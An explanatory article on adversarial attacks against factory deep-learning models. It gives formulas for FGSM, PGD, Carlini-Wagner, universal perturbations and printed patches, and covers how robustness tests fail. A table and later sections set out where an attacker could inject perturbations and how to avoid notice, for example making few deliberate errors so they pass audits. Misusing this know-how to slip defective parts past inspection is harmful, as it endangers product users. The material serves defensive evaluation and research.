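# Adversarial examples against deep learning in factories and industrial plants

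## What is an adversarial example, and what does deep learning do in a factory?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. In a factory, the input is usually a photograph of a product or a set of sensor readings. Philips makes shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands, with a decorative part that sits against or very close to the user's skin, so a flaw in it could affect how the shaver works or even how safe it is. In an automated inspection of such a part, a camera photographs it and a neural network labels the photograph good or defective. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to the photograph of a scratched part before the network receives it, and the label changes from defective to good. A person looking at the picture would still see the scratch, but the part is sorted with the good ones. *Machine Beats Machine*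 (2022) describes a set of 1,194 images of this shaver part, some of which researchers had altered in this way for an experiment.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed that barely visible changes to images could make deep networks misclassify them, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for this weakness and a quick way to exploit it.

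### What the models decide

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and its best-documented industrial use is visual inspection. *Deep Learning for Automated Visual Inspection in Manufacturing and Maintenance* (2024), a survey of 196 papers, groups inspection models by task. The simplest models sort parts into accept and reject. Others name the type of defect, which matters when workers can repair some kinds of damage but must scrap parts with others. Detection models mark where the defect is, and some also classify what they find. For example, they can find every bolt in a picture of an assembly and label each one present, missing, rusty or cracked. Most of the surveyed models were convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across the whole image. Manufacturers have good reason to want such models, since older studies cited in the survey put human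 error at 20% to 30% on complex inspection tasks.

In 97% of those papers the model learned from labelled examples, and half the datasets had 2,500 images or fewer. A well-run line makes few defective parts to photograph. Anomaly detectors avoid this shortage by learning only from good parts and flagging whatever differs from them. One vendor, A.I.MATICS, advertises an electronics inspection system that needs three to five good parts to set up, according to Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026). On MVTec AD, the benchmark that most researchers use, the best detectors exceed 99.9% AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates good parts from bad, with 50% equal to chance. But *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows that two recent detectors that do very well on MVTec AD miss defects in datasets closer to real production, even without an attack.

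Process plants such as refineries and chemical works rely more on sensor readings than on images. A fault-diagnosis model takes recent temperatures, pressures and flows and identifies the fault that best explains them, such as a sticking valve. Predictive maintenance models estimate when a gearbox or motor will fail, so that the plant can repair it first. These plants also use anomaly detectors, which learn the normal readings and raise an alarm at anything else, whether the cause is a worn pump or an intruder on the network.

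Cameras also guide robots that pick parts out of bins or have to avoid colliding with people nearby. The US standards institute, NIST, lists monitoring production floors for hazards among the uses of AI in manufacturing. Some safety systems check that workers are wearing protective equipment, and others stop heavy machinery when they detect a person near it. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a study of European industry, lists adversarial attacks on vision systems among the difficulties that researchers have reported for such systems.

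### How many factories use them

Published figures for AI use in manufacturing differ by a factor of more than twenty, and the low ones are official. According to the OECD, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used any AI in 2024, up from about 7% in 2021. Only 2.8% used it to optimise production, which includes quality control, predictive maintenance and autonomous robots, and 2.7% used image recognition. Text mining was more common than either. About a quarter of pharmaceutical and electronics companies used some form of AI, well above the share in other industries.

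The high figures come mostly from companies that sell to factories. Parsec (2026), a software vendor, surveyed 1,200 manufacturing leaders and found that 72% had adopted AI in some form, though only 10% had done so at scale. Cognex, which makes machine-vision equipment, surveyed more than 500 manufacturers, equipment makers and integrators and found that 57% already used AI in their vision systems (BriefGlance, *Cognex Report*, 2026). In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, manufacturers used AI most for quality, at 62%.

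Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. A vendor's survey tends to reach people already interested in automation, while the EU figure covers all firms with at least ten employees. Timing also explains some of it. The OECD puts AI use across all EU sectors at 13% of firms in 2024, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts it at 20% in 2025; use in manufacturing has presumably risen too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17% to 20% of U.S. businesses between December 2025 and May 2026, but that is for the whole economy, and since November 2025 the question has covered "any business function", so a machine shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts. A fair guess is that models an attacker could fool make decisions in a small minority of factories, disproportionately large ones that make electronics,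 medicines and vehicles.

### The definition

Write x for the original input, f for the model and f(x) for the model's answer. The attacker adds a perturbation, δ. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size the attacker may use. Definitions usually leave unstated that the model's original answer must be right and that the perturbation must not change what the right answer is. The budget exists to exclude cases where the attacker paints the scratch out of the photograph altogether, because the network would then be correct about the picture it received.

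The definition needs adjusting for industrial models that do not return a label. An anomaly detector computes a score s(x) and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. To hide a defect with s(x) > τ, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that s(x + δ) ≤ τ. For a model that predicts how many hours a bearing will last, researchers must first decide how large an error counts as a successful attack.

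Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, the darkest and brightest values the image format allows. Sensor data have a similar constraint, because a reading outside the instrument's range would reveal the attack at once.

A budget is hard to interpret unless you know which measure of size it uses. L0 counts how many numbers in the input have changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change.

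Suppose an attacker alters a greyscale photograph of one million pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255. Changing one pixel by 100 levels gives a perturbation with an L0 size of 1 and L2 and L-infinity sizes of 100. Changing every pixel by one level gives an L0 size of one million, an L2 size of 1,000 and an L-infinity size of 1. The second change is ten times larger than the first by L2 but a hundred times smaller by L-infinity, and it is the one a person would fail to see.

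Sensor readings need scaling first, because degrees and bars cannot be added together. One way is to express each reading as a fraction of its instrument's range. In a plant with sixteen instruments, changing the reading of one thermometer with a range of 0 to 200 °C by 10 °C then gives an L0 of 1, and an L2 and L-infinity of 0.05. Changing all sixteen readings by 1% of their range, which is 2 °C on the thermometer, gives an L0 of 16, an L2 of 0.04 and an L-infinity of 0.01. The second attack is smaller by L2 and L-infinity, but it may be much harder to carry out because the attacker has to control sixteen data channels. L0 therefore has a direct practical meaning in a plant that it lacks in a photograph.

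A perturbation can also be too small to work. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, so the camera or the file rounds off any change smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. This limit offers only limited protection, because they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

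### Other attacks, and ordinary trouble

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model that is already in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model itself is faulty. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy meant to give the field a common vocabulary, separates the two. A factory has good reason to do the same, because securing the camera and its cable does nothing for a model trained on doctored images. The distinction matters even more for systems that learn from a handful of good parts, since one bad sample among five is a fifth of the training data.

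In model theft, an attacker copies a model, often by sending it many inputs and recording the answers. The theft itself doesn't cause any part to be mislabeled, but the attacker can use the copy, called a surrogate model, to prepare an evasion attack.

Dust on a lens, a vibrating mount or a failing lamp also changes the input, but these are not attacks because nobody chose the disturbance to fool the model. They can still make a model much less accurate. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a surface-defect classifier that reached 99.26% accuracy on clean test images. When they artificially degraded the images, accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mild setting and below 40% at stronger ones. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for small models that answer questions about inspection images, also tests for motion blur and low lighting.

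Szegedy and colleagues measured how much that choice matters, using images of handwritten digits. For one small network, perturbations with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, were enough to make it misread every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. A model that handles noise and blur well may still be easy to attack. The networks were tiny by present standards, but the comparison shows why a plant's routine tests for bad lighting reveal little about its exposure to deliberate attacks.

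How much the attacker knows about the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and all its learned weights, and can work out exactly how the output responds to each pixel or reading. A black-box attacker has neither and must rely on the answers the model returns, or on a surrogate model. NIST makes the same distinction between evasion attacks. White-box experiments are best read as worst cases, but a factory should not assume that its model is secret. According to the OECD, about 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI products in 2024, and fewer than 2% developed AI in-house. An attacker who buys the same product, or downloads the open-source model it is built on, may learn a lot about the target without going near the plant.

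### "Imperceptible" where nobody is looking

Early research called a perturbation imperceptible if a person comparing the original and altered pictures could not tell them apart. On a production line, there is usually nobody to make that comparison. The camera sends the picture to the network, the network returns a label, and a mechanical arm acts on it. An attack therefore has to evade whatever checks the plant uses instead of having a person look at the pictures.

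Some of that checking is automatic. Software can reject an image that is too dark or out of focus, and a control system can raise an alarm when a temperature leaves its permitted range or jumps faster than is physically possible. A perturbation of one grey level, or of 1% of a sensor's range, would pass most of these simple tests.

Audits are harder to escape, even with a small perturbation, because an inspector who examines accepted parts by hand will see a scratch however the photograph was altered. The attacker's best way to avoid notice is to cause few errors. A classifier with 99.26% accuracy already gets about seven images in every thousand wrong, and a few deliberate errors would look like ordinary ones.

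An engineer may also open a stored image months later, after a customer complains. A small perturbation leaves the defect visible, so the engineer will see the scratch and the label "good", and will most likely conclude that the model missed the defect. To recognise an attack, the engineer would need an untouched copy of the image for comparison, or a statistical test. Such tests can work. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), a study from the engineering company Bosch, showed that a small additional network could detect perturbations that people could hardly see, and do so surprisingly well. The study also presented an attack that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and a way to train the detector to resist it.

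A change that is obvious to the eye can also go unnoticed if nobody looks at the images and no check covers the right property. For example, an adversarial patch is a printed pattern that misleads a vision model from one corner of the scene. Anyone in the room would notice it, but an unattended inspection station may have nobody there to see it.

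## How is an adversarial perturbation calculated?

To calculate a perturbation, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value or sensor reading would push the model towards a wrong answer, then changes them all at once. Each change can be tiny because the effects of so many changes add up.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows this most clearly. It multiplies every pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score:

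s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In this example, a positive score s means "good" and a negative score means "defective". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability that the part is good. The input is a small greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. A scratched part gets a score of −2.0, which gives a probability of 0.12 that it is good, so the model rejects it.

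Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight or darkening one with a negative weight by that much adds about 0.0004 to the score. Ten thousand such changes add 3.9. The score becomes +1.9, the probability rises to 0.87, and the scratched part passes.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 2/255 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.04. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to n and the random one in proportion to √n, so with 10,000 pixels the deliberate shift is √10,000 = 100 times as large. With a single reading from each of 50 sensors, the factor would be about 7, but many fault-diagnosis models take in a window of recent readings, and with 100 readings from each sensor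 it would be about 70.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changing each of a linear model's n inputs by ε can shift its weighted sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, which is a large change to each pixel, though people can still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for it to hold. Many networks are made up of a very large number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an original image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*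 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the score of the wrong class rises in a nearly straight line along such a path. Both findings can be true, since many short pieces with similar slopes make a nearly straight line. The linear explanation probably accounts well for why attacks work over short distances, but it explains their other properties poorly.

### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so an attacker uses a gradient to measure each pixel's effect. The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the model's output for input x fits the correct label y. Training software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the training software can compute it for all pixels in one pass.

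The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. Any pixel that leaves the valid brightness range is set to the nearest limit. On a linear classifier, this is the same attack as in the worked example. With ε = 0.25, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

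One step is often not enough for a deep network because the gradient changes as the picture changes. A direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back within that limit. With ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5/255, a pixel's value might rise for three steps and then fall because its neighbours have changed. The attacker usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image and may repeat the run from several others.

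Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. They also treated PGD as half of a training problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss and the designer chooses weights that keep that maximum low. This is the basis of adversarial training, a defence described in a later section.

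Both formulas push the model away from the right answer without choosing a wrong one. That is enough when the only labels are "good" and "defective". If a model also names the type of defect, though, turning "scratch" into "dent" still gets the part rejected. An attacker who wants the part accepted needs a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for the desired label t instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

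### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation and try to maximize the model's error within that limit. Other methods search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail, which makes them useful for estimating how robust the model is.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the shortest way there:

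r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the worked example, the length of w is 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 2.0/5 = 0.4. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, this is a change of 0.4/√10,000 = 0.004 per pixel, or about one brightness step (1/255). The budget of 2/255 was roughly twice what the attacker needed.

For a deep network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image, moves the image to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each boundary and moves toward the closest. On GoogLeNet, the perturbation averaged 0.19% of the image's magnitude, against 4.7% for FGSM with its budget set to fool 90% of the images. DeepFool took ten times as long, but still less than a second per image on 2015 hardware. It does not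 guarantee the smallest possible change, and crossing the nearest boundary may change the label to another type of defect.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower and more exact. It chooses δ to minimise

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before the model converts its scores to probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The term ‖δ‖² keeps the perturbation small. The term g stays above zero while any other class outscores t. With κ = 0, g stops affecting the search once t's score matches the highest of the others, while a larger κ makes the attack continue until the model is confident in the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search puts too much weight on changing the label and produces a larger perturbation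 than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried a series of values for c and kept the smallest that worked.

When they compared versions of this objective, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, whereas FGSM takes a single step. That is practical for testing a model in a laboratory, but far too slow for altering photographs on a line that inspects several parts a second. The extra computation can, however, find very small perturbations that work. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

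### A few pixels, one pattern or a patch

A sparse attack changes few values but may change them a lot. In the worked example, a mid-grey pixel can change by as much as 0.5, which shifts the score by 0.025. Changing just over 80 pixels by this much, fewer than 1% of the picture, would therefore move the scratched part across the boundary.

Choosing which pixels to change is difficult because the number of changed pixels, L0, has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack, identified pixels that had little effect on the result, fixed those at their original values, and ran the attack again on the rest. An older method, JSMA, instead alters the most influential pixels step by step until the label changes. In a plant, these sparse attacks suit an intruder who controls only one or a few instruments.

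A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. For a linear classifier, every FGSM perturbation is universal, because its formula, ε·sign(w), does not contain the photograph. The same 10,000 small changes add 3.9 to the score of any part, unless some pixels are already at the edge of the brightness range. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that deep networks have such patterns too, and that a pattern computed for one network often fools others. In symbols, the attacker looks for one v such that

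f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most images x, while ‖v‖ ≤ ε

According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), researchers often set ε to 10/255 for universal perturbations, five times the value in the worked example. The larger change helps one perturbation work on many images. *CD-UAP* (2020) notes that an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, so nobody has to run an optimisation while parts move past the camera.

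Inspection may suit a single perturbation applied to every image, because the photographs on one line show the same part in the same position under the same lamp and so vary far less than a collection of everyday photographs. If the perturbation pushes every image towards "good", only the defective parts change label. However, a reject rate that suddenly drops to zero would attract attention.

An adversarial patch gives up on being small. The attacker may do anything inside one area and nothing outside it:

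x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the printed pattern. No ε limits how much the pixels inside the patch can change. The attacker improves p with the same kind of gradient steps as before, but averages them over many photographs, positions, angles and lighting conditions so that the pattern still works when a real camera photographs it.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists the main physical attacks on vision models from 2017 onwards, including patches, stickers, clothing and projected light. None targets an inspection model, but sixteen target systems that detect people, five of them infrared. Some factories rely on person detection to stop machinery.

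### Models that do more than choose a label

PGD can attack models other than classifiers. The attacker needs a numerical measure of success and a gradient for improving it, so attacking a different kind of model mostly means choosing a different measure.

A defect detector returns boxes. It proposes many candidate boxes, gives each a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold τ. To hide a scratch, the attacker has to push down every box that covers it, because a neighbouring box will take over if only the best one disappears. A suitable objective is the highest confidence among those boxes, which the attacker lowers until

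maxⱼ cⱼ(x + δ) < τ

An attacker can get a good part rejected by raising the score of one box anywhere in the image above τ. False rejects should therefore be easier to cause than false accepts, other things being equal, although the perturbation budget needed for either depends on the model.

For an anomaly detector, the objective is the anomaly score itself. The FGSM step for hiding a defect becomes

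x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓs(x))

and a plus sign in place of the minus produces false alarms. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it as g(x). Because it has practised only on normal data, it rebuilds abnormal data badly, and the error s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖² serves as the score. The attacker looks for a nearby input that the network happens to rebuild well. With a model that predicts the remaining life of a bearing, the attacker can simply push the predicted number of hours up or down.

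Attacks designed for images need little new mathematics to work on sensor data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) adapted the standard attacks to the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used chemical process dataset. The model's input is a table with a row for each sensor and a column for each moment in a sliding window. The perturbation is a table of the same shape in which no entry may exceed ε. They implemented FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, along with random noise of ±ε and an attack through a surrogate model.

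PGD adjusts the whole window at once, which is harder to do in a running plant because the older readings have already reached the control system. An attacker working live can choose only the newest column, and that choice stays in the window until the window moves past it. Results for whole windows therefore assume that the attacker either planned the sequence in advance or can change past readings.

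### Attacks without the model's internals

All of the methods so far except random noise need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can build a substitute model or experiment on the target.

The attacker trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, to reproduce the target's answers on a collected set of inputs, then runs FGSM or PGD on it. Many of the resulting perturbations also fool the target, an effect called transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models hosted by Amazon and Google, after 800 queries to train the surrogate. The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that deep networks and logistic regression, a linear method, could both serve as surrogates for every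 type of model studied except decision trees.

Many plants archive labelled inspection photographs for quality records, and process plants log sensor readings next to alarms. A factory may leave these archives exposed because nobody thinks of them as secret, and an attacker who copies either one can use it to train a surrogate.

Query-based attacks search by trial and error instead of using a surrogate model. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes of +ε and −ε. It then changes the perturbation in a randomly placed square and sends the new image to the model. It keeps the change if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes has narrowed, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink during the search, which stops as soon as the model mislabels the image.

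This crude procedure works well. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on three standard ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images. The average number of queries was between 31 and 197, depending on the model. For one model the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone were often enough.

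Square Attack needs the model's score for each class, and it usually has to submit several versions of the same picture, sometimes hundreds. A typical inspection station photographs each part only once and passes only a label to the reject mechanism, though the scores may appear on an operator's screen or in a log file. Some attacks need only the label, but they have less information to work with. Running the search on a live line would also be conspicuous, because every unsuccessful query returns "defective", and a long run of rejects would probably draw someone's attention. An attacker who has bought the same inspection system and tests it at home is more worrying, because they can query it repeatedly without being noticed.

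### Why a weak attack makes a model look safe

Engineers use the same attacks to test their own models. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. A weak attack can therefore make robust accuracy look higher than it is.

FGSM can fail against a model that is still vulnerable, as the linear classifier shows. Multiplying all its weights, and b, by 1,000 leaves every part's label unchanged, and an attacker can fool the model exactly as before. But the scratched part now has a score of −2,000, and the probability that it is good is so close to zero that a computer stores it as exactly zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero and changes nothing, so the model appears to withstand the attack,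 a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Gradient masking led researchers to overestimate defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that it shrank the gradients used in those attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by scaling the scores back down and making two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own, stronger attacks succeeded on every image.

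PGD can fail in the same way, which limits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, known as cross-entropy. They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss
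- the same method with a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so cannot be misled by them

If any of the four attacks fools the model on an image, that image counts as a failure. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models whose designers had reported robust accuracy. It gave a lower figure than the reported one for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

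One of those models, a classifier of small colour photographs, shows why a single attack is not enough. Its clean accuracy was 93.5%, and its designers reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% at ε = 8/255. The improved PGD with the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 89.5%, so that test alone would have made it look almost invulnerable. Square Attack reduced it to 35.8%, and changing the loss in PGD reduced it to zero. When a black-box attack lowers accuracy that much more than a white-box one, the gradients are almost certainly misleading.

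AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Modest shortcuts seem to affect its results little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracy figures were only about 0.5% too high. Newer tools add checks to the attacks. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) first screens a model for misleading gradients, partly by comparing white-box with black-box results. It then repeats the attacks under several measures of perturbation size, because a model that resists small changes to every pixel may still be fooled by large changes to a few.

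An attack's strength also depends on the software library used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. Nominally the same attack, the self-adjusting PGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, ART. A quality engineer who uses a weak implementation could therefore conclude that a model is robust when it is easy to fool.

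Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A model with a new defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. A more basic difficulty for factories is that part of the standard AutoAttack cannot run on a model that only accepts or rejects, because it uses a loss that compares the scores of at least four classes. AutoAttack also does not cover models that output bounding boxes or anomaly scores. Whoever tests such models has to write the attack's objective by hand, and a poorly chosen objective can make a model look safe, just as a masked gradient does.

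## Where in a factory can a perturbation be introduced?

An attacker can add a perturbation at any point between the part and the model's decision. In an inspection station, light from a lamp bounces off the part and passes through a lens to a sensor, whose electronics turn it into numbers. The numbers travel along a cable or network, are usually saved in an image file, and reach the inference server, the computer that runs the model. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sorts attacks on vehicle cameras into eight classes along much the same path. The table follows the inspection station's path, and its last column is a guess about typical plants.

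| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | One pattern for all images, or fitted to each? | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part's surface | Handling parts before inspection, for example at a supplier | One per type of part, unless the attacker photographs each part first | Anyone who handles the part later |
| Surroundings of the part | A moment inside the station or robot cell | One for all | Operators and cleaners |
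| Lighting | A clear line to the part and somewhere to hide a lamp | Usually one for all | Operators, unless the light is infrared; anyone who looks at the images |
| Lens or its cover | A few minutes alone with the camera | One for all | Maintenance staff, who may take the damage for wear |
| Sensor electronics | A loudspeaker, laser or transmitter within range | One for all, and coarse | Few people on the floor, though the data may look odd |
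| Cable or network | A device on the cable, or control of a computer on the network | Fitted to each, if there is time | Network staff, if they monitor that part of the plant |
| Image file | Permission to write to the image folder | Fitted to each | IT staff, through file logs or checksums |
| Inference server | Administrator rights | Fitted to each, using the model's own gradients | IT staff |

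### The cable, the file and the server

An attacker who can alter the digital images has the most freedom, because they can compute a new perturbation for each image and it reaches the model almost unchanged. Industrial cameras usually send their images unencrypted, so a device spliced into the cable could alter them on the way. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes HitM, an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. HitM's developers tested it on simulated driving and everyday photographs.

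Time is the main limit. *DeSVig* (Li, Ota and colleagues, 2020) studied models that recognise electronic components over a 5G network, and put the longest acceptable delay in real-time industrial applications at under 5 milliseconds. Suppose one gradient takes 2 ms to compute. FGSM needs one gradient and would fit within the limit, while PGD with 40 steps would take 80 ms. That could still be fast enough on a line that inspects ten parts a second, if the reject arm sits far enough down the belt. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because it is computed in advance.

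Stored files are the most convenient place to experiment, and most studies of inspection models, including the one on Philips shaver parts, used altered files. Some file formats have a transparency channel that can hold a perturbation invisible to people, which a later section covers.

An intruder with administrator rights on the inference server has little reason to compute a perturbation, since they could simply change the label from "defective" to "good". An adversarial image has one advantage over a forged label, though, because an engineer who runs the model again on the stored photograph will still get "good", which matches the record.

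Sensor readings take a similar route through PLCs and SCADA. An intruder who can falsify the values there does not need to tamper with the sensors, as a later section on anomaly detectors describes.

### Why printed patterns often fail

A physical attack needs no access to a computer, so it suits someone who can reach the part or the camera but not the network. It is harder than altering the image digitally because the attacker controls the object but not the image the model receives. Printing changes the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and the pattern's appearance changes with viewing angle and distance.

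Patterns computed without allowing for this often stop working. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes tests of printed adversarial patches designed to hide objects from two standard detectors. The detectors recognised the objects with average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98 without a patch, and still 0.88 and 0.93 with one. The paper also compares two patches inserted digitally with the same patches applied as stickers. More than 99% of the pixel values differed, some by over 200 of the 255 brightness levels.

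The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker simulates many photographs of the altered object and looks for one pattern that works on average across all of them:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(t | V(x′)) − λ · d(V(x′), V(x)) ]

V is a randomly chosen view, which may rotate the object, move it, relight it or add camera noise, and V(x′) is the picture the camera would take. P(t | V(x′)) is the probability the model gives to the attacker's desired label t. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look in that view, and λ sets how heavily to penalise the difference. E is the average over all views. In practice, the attacker draws a batch of views at each step and follows their average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for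 three-dimensional objects and kept up to 80% of each batch for the next step, because rendering new views took a lot of computation.

Researchers coloured a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A baseball altered in the same way was classified as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Both attacks assumed white-box access to the classifier.

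A perturbation usually has to be larger to work across more views. Athalye and colleagues made very small changes to flat images that stayed adversarial under rotation, shifting, rescaling and changes of brightness. For three-dimensional objects seen from all sides, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows why. Changing each pixel by about one brightness step was enough to move the scratched part across the boundary. Suppose the part then shifts by one pixel, and the weights follow no pattern from one pixel to the next. The changes no longer line up with the weights, so they mostly cancel out. To cover several positions, the attacker has to change each pixel in the direction that works for most of those positions. With four unrelated positions, the perturbation must be 2.7 times as large, and with 100 it must be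 almost 13 times as large, or about 13 brightness steps. Real networks should require a smaller increase, because they respond in similar ways to neighbouring positions.

An inspection station makes this part of the attacker's job easier because its lamp and camera are fixed, so the perturbation has to work in far fewer views. A 2016 experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Ordinary adversarial examples printed on a page still worked when a phone camera photographed the page almost straight on.

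The attacker's own errors remain, however. If a camera covers 10 cm with 2,000 pixels, each pixel shows 0.05 mm of the part, and nobody can place a sticker that precisely by hand. A supplier who prints labels or surface patterns by machine could come closer.

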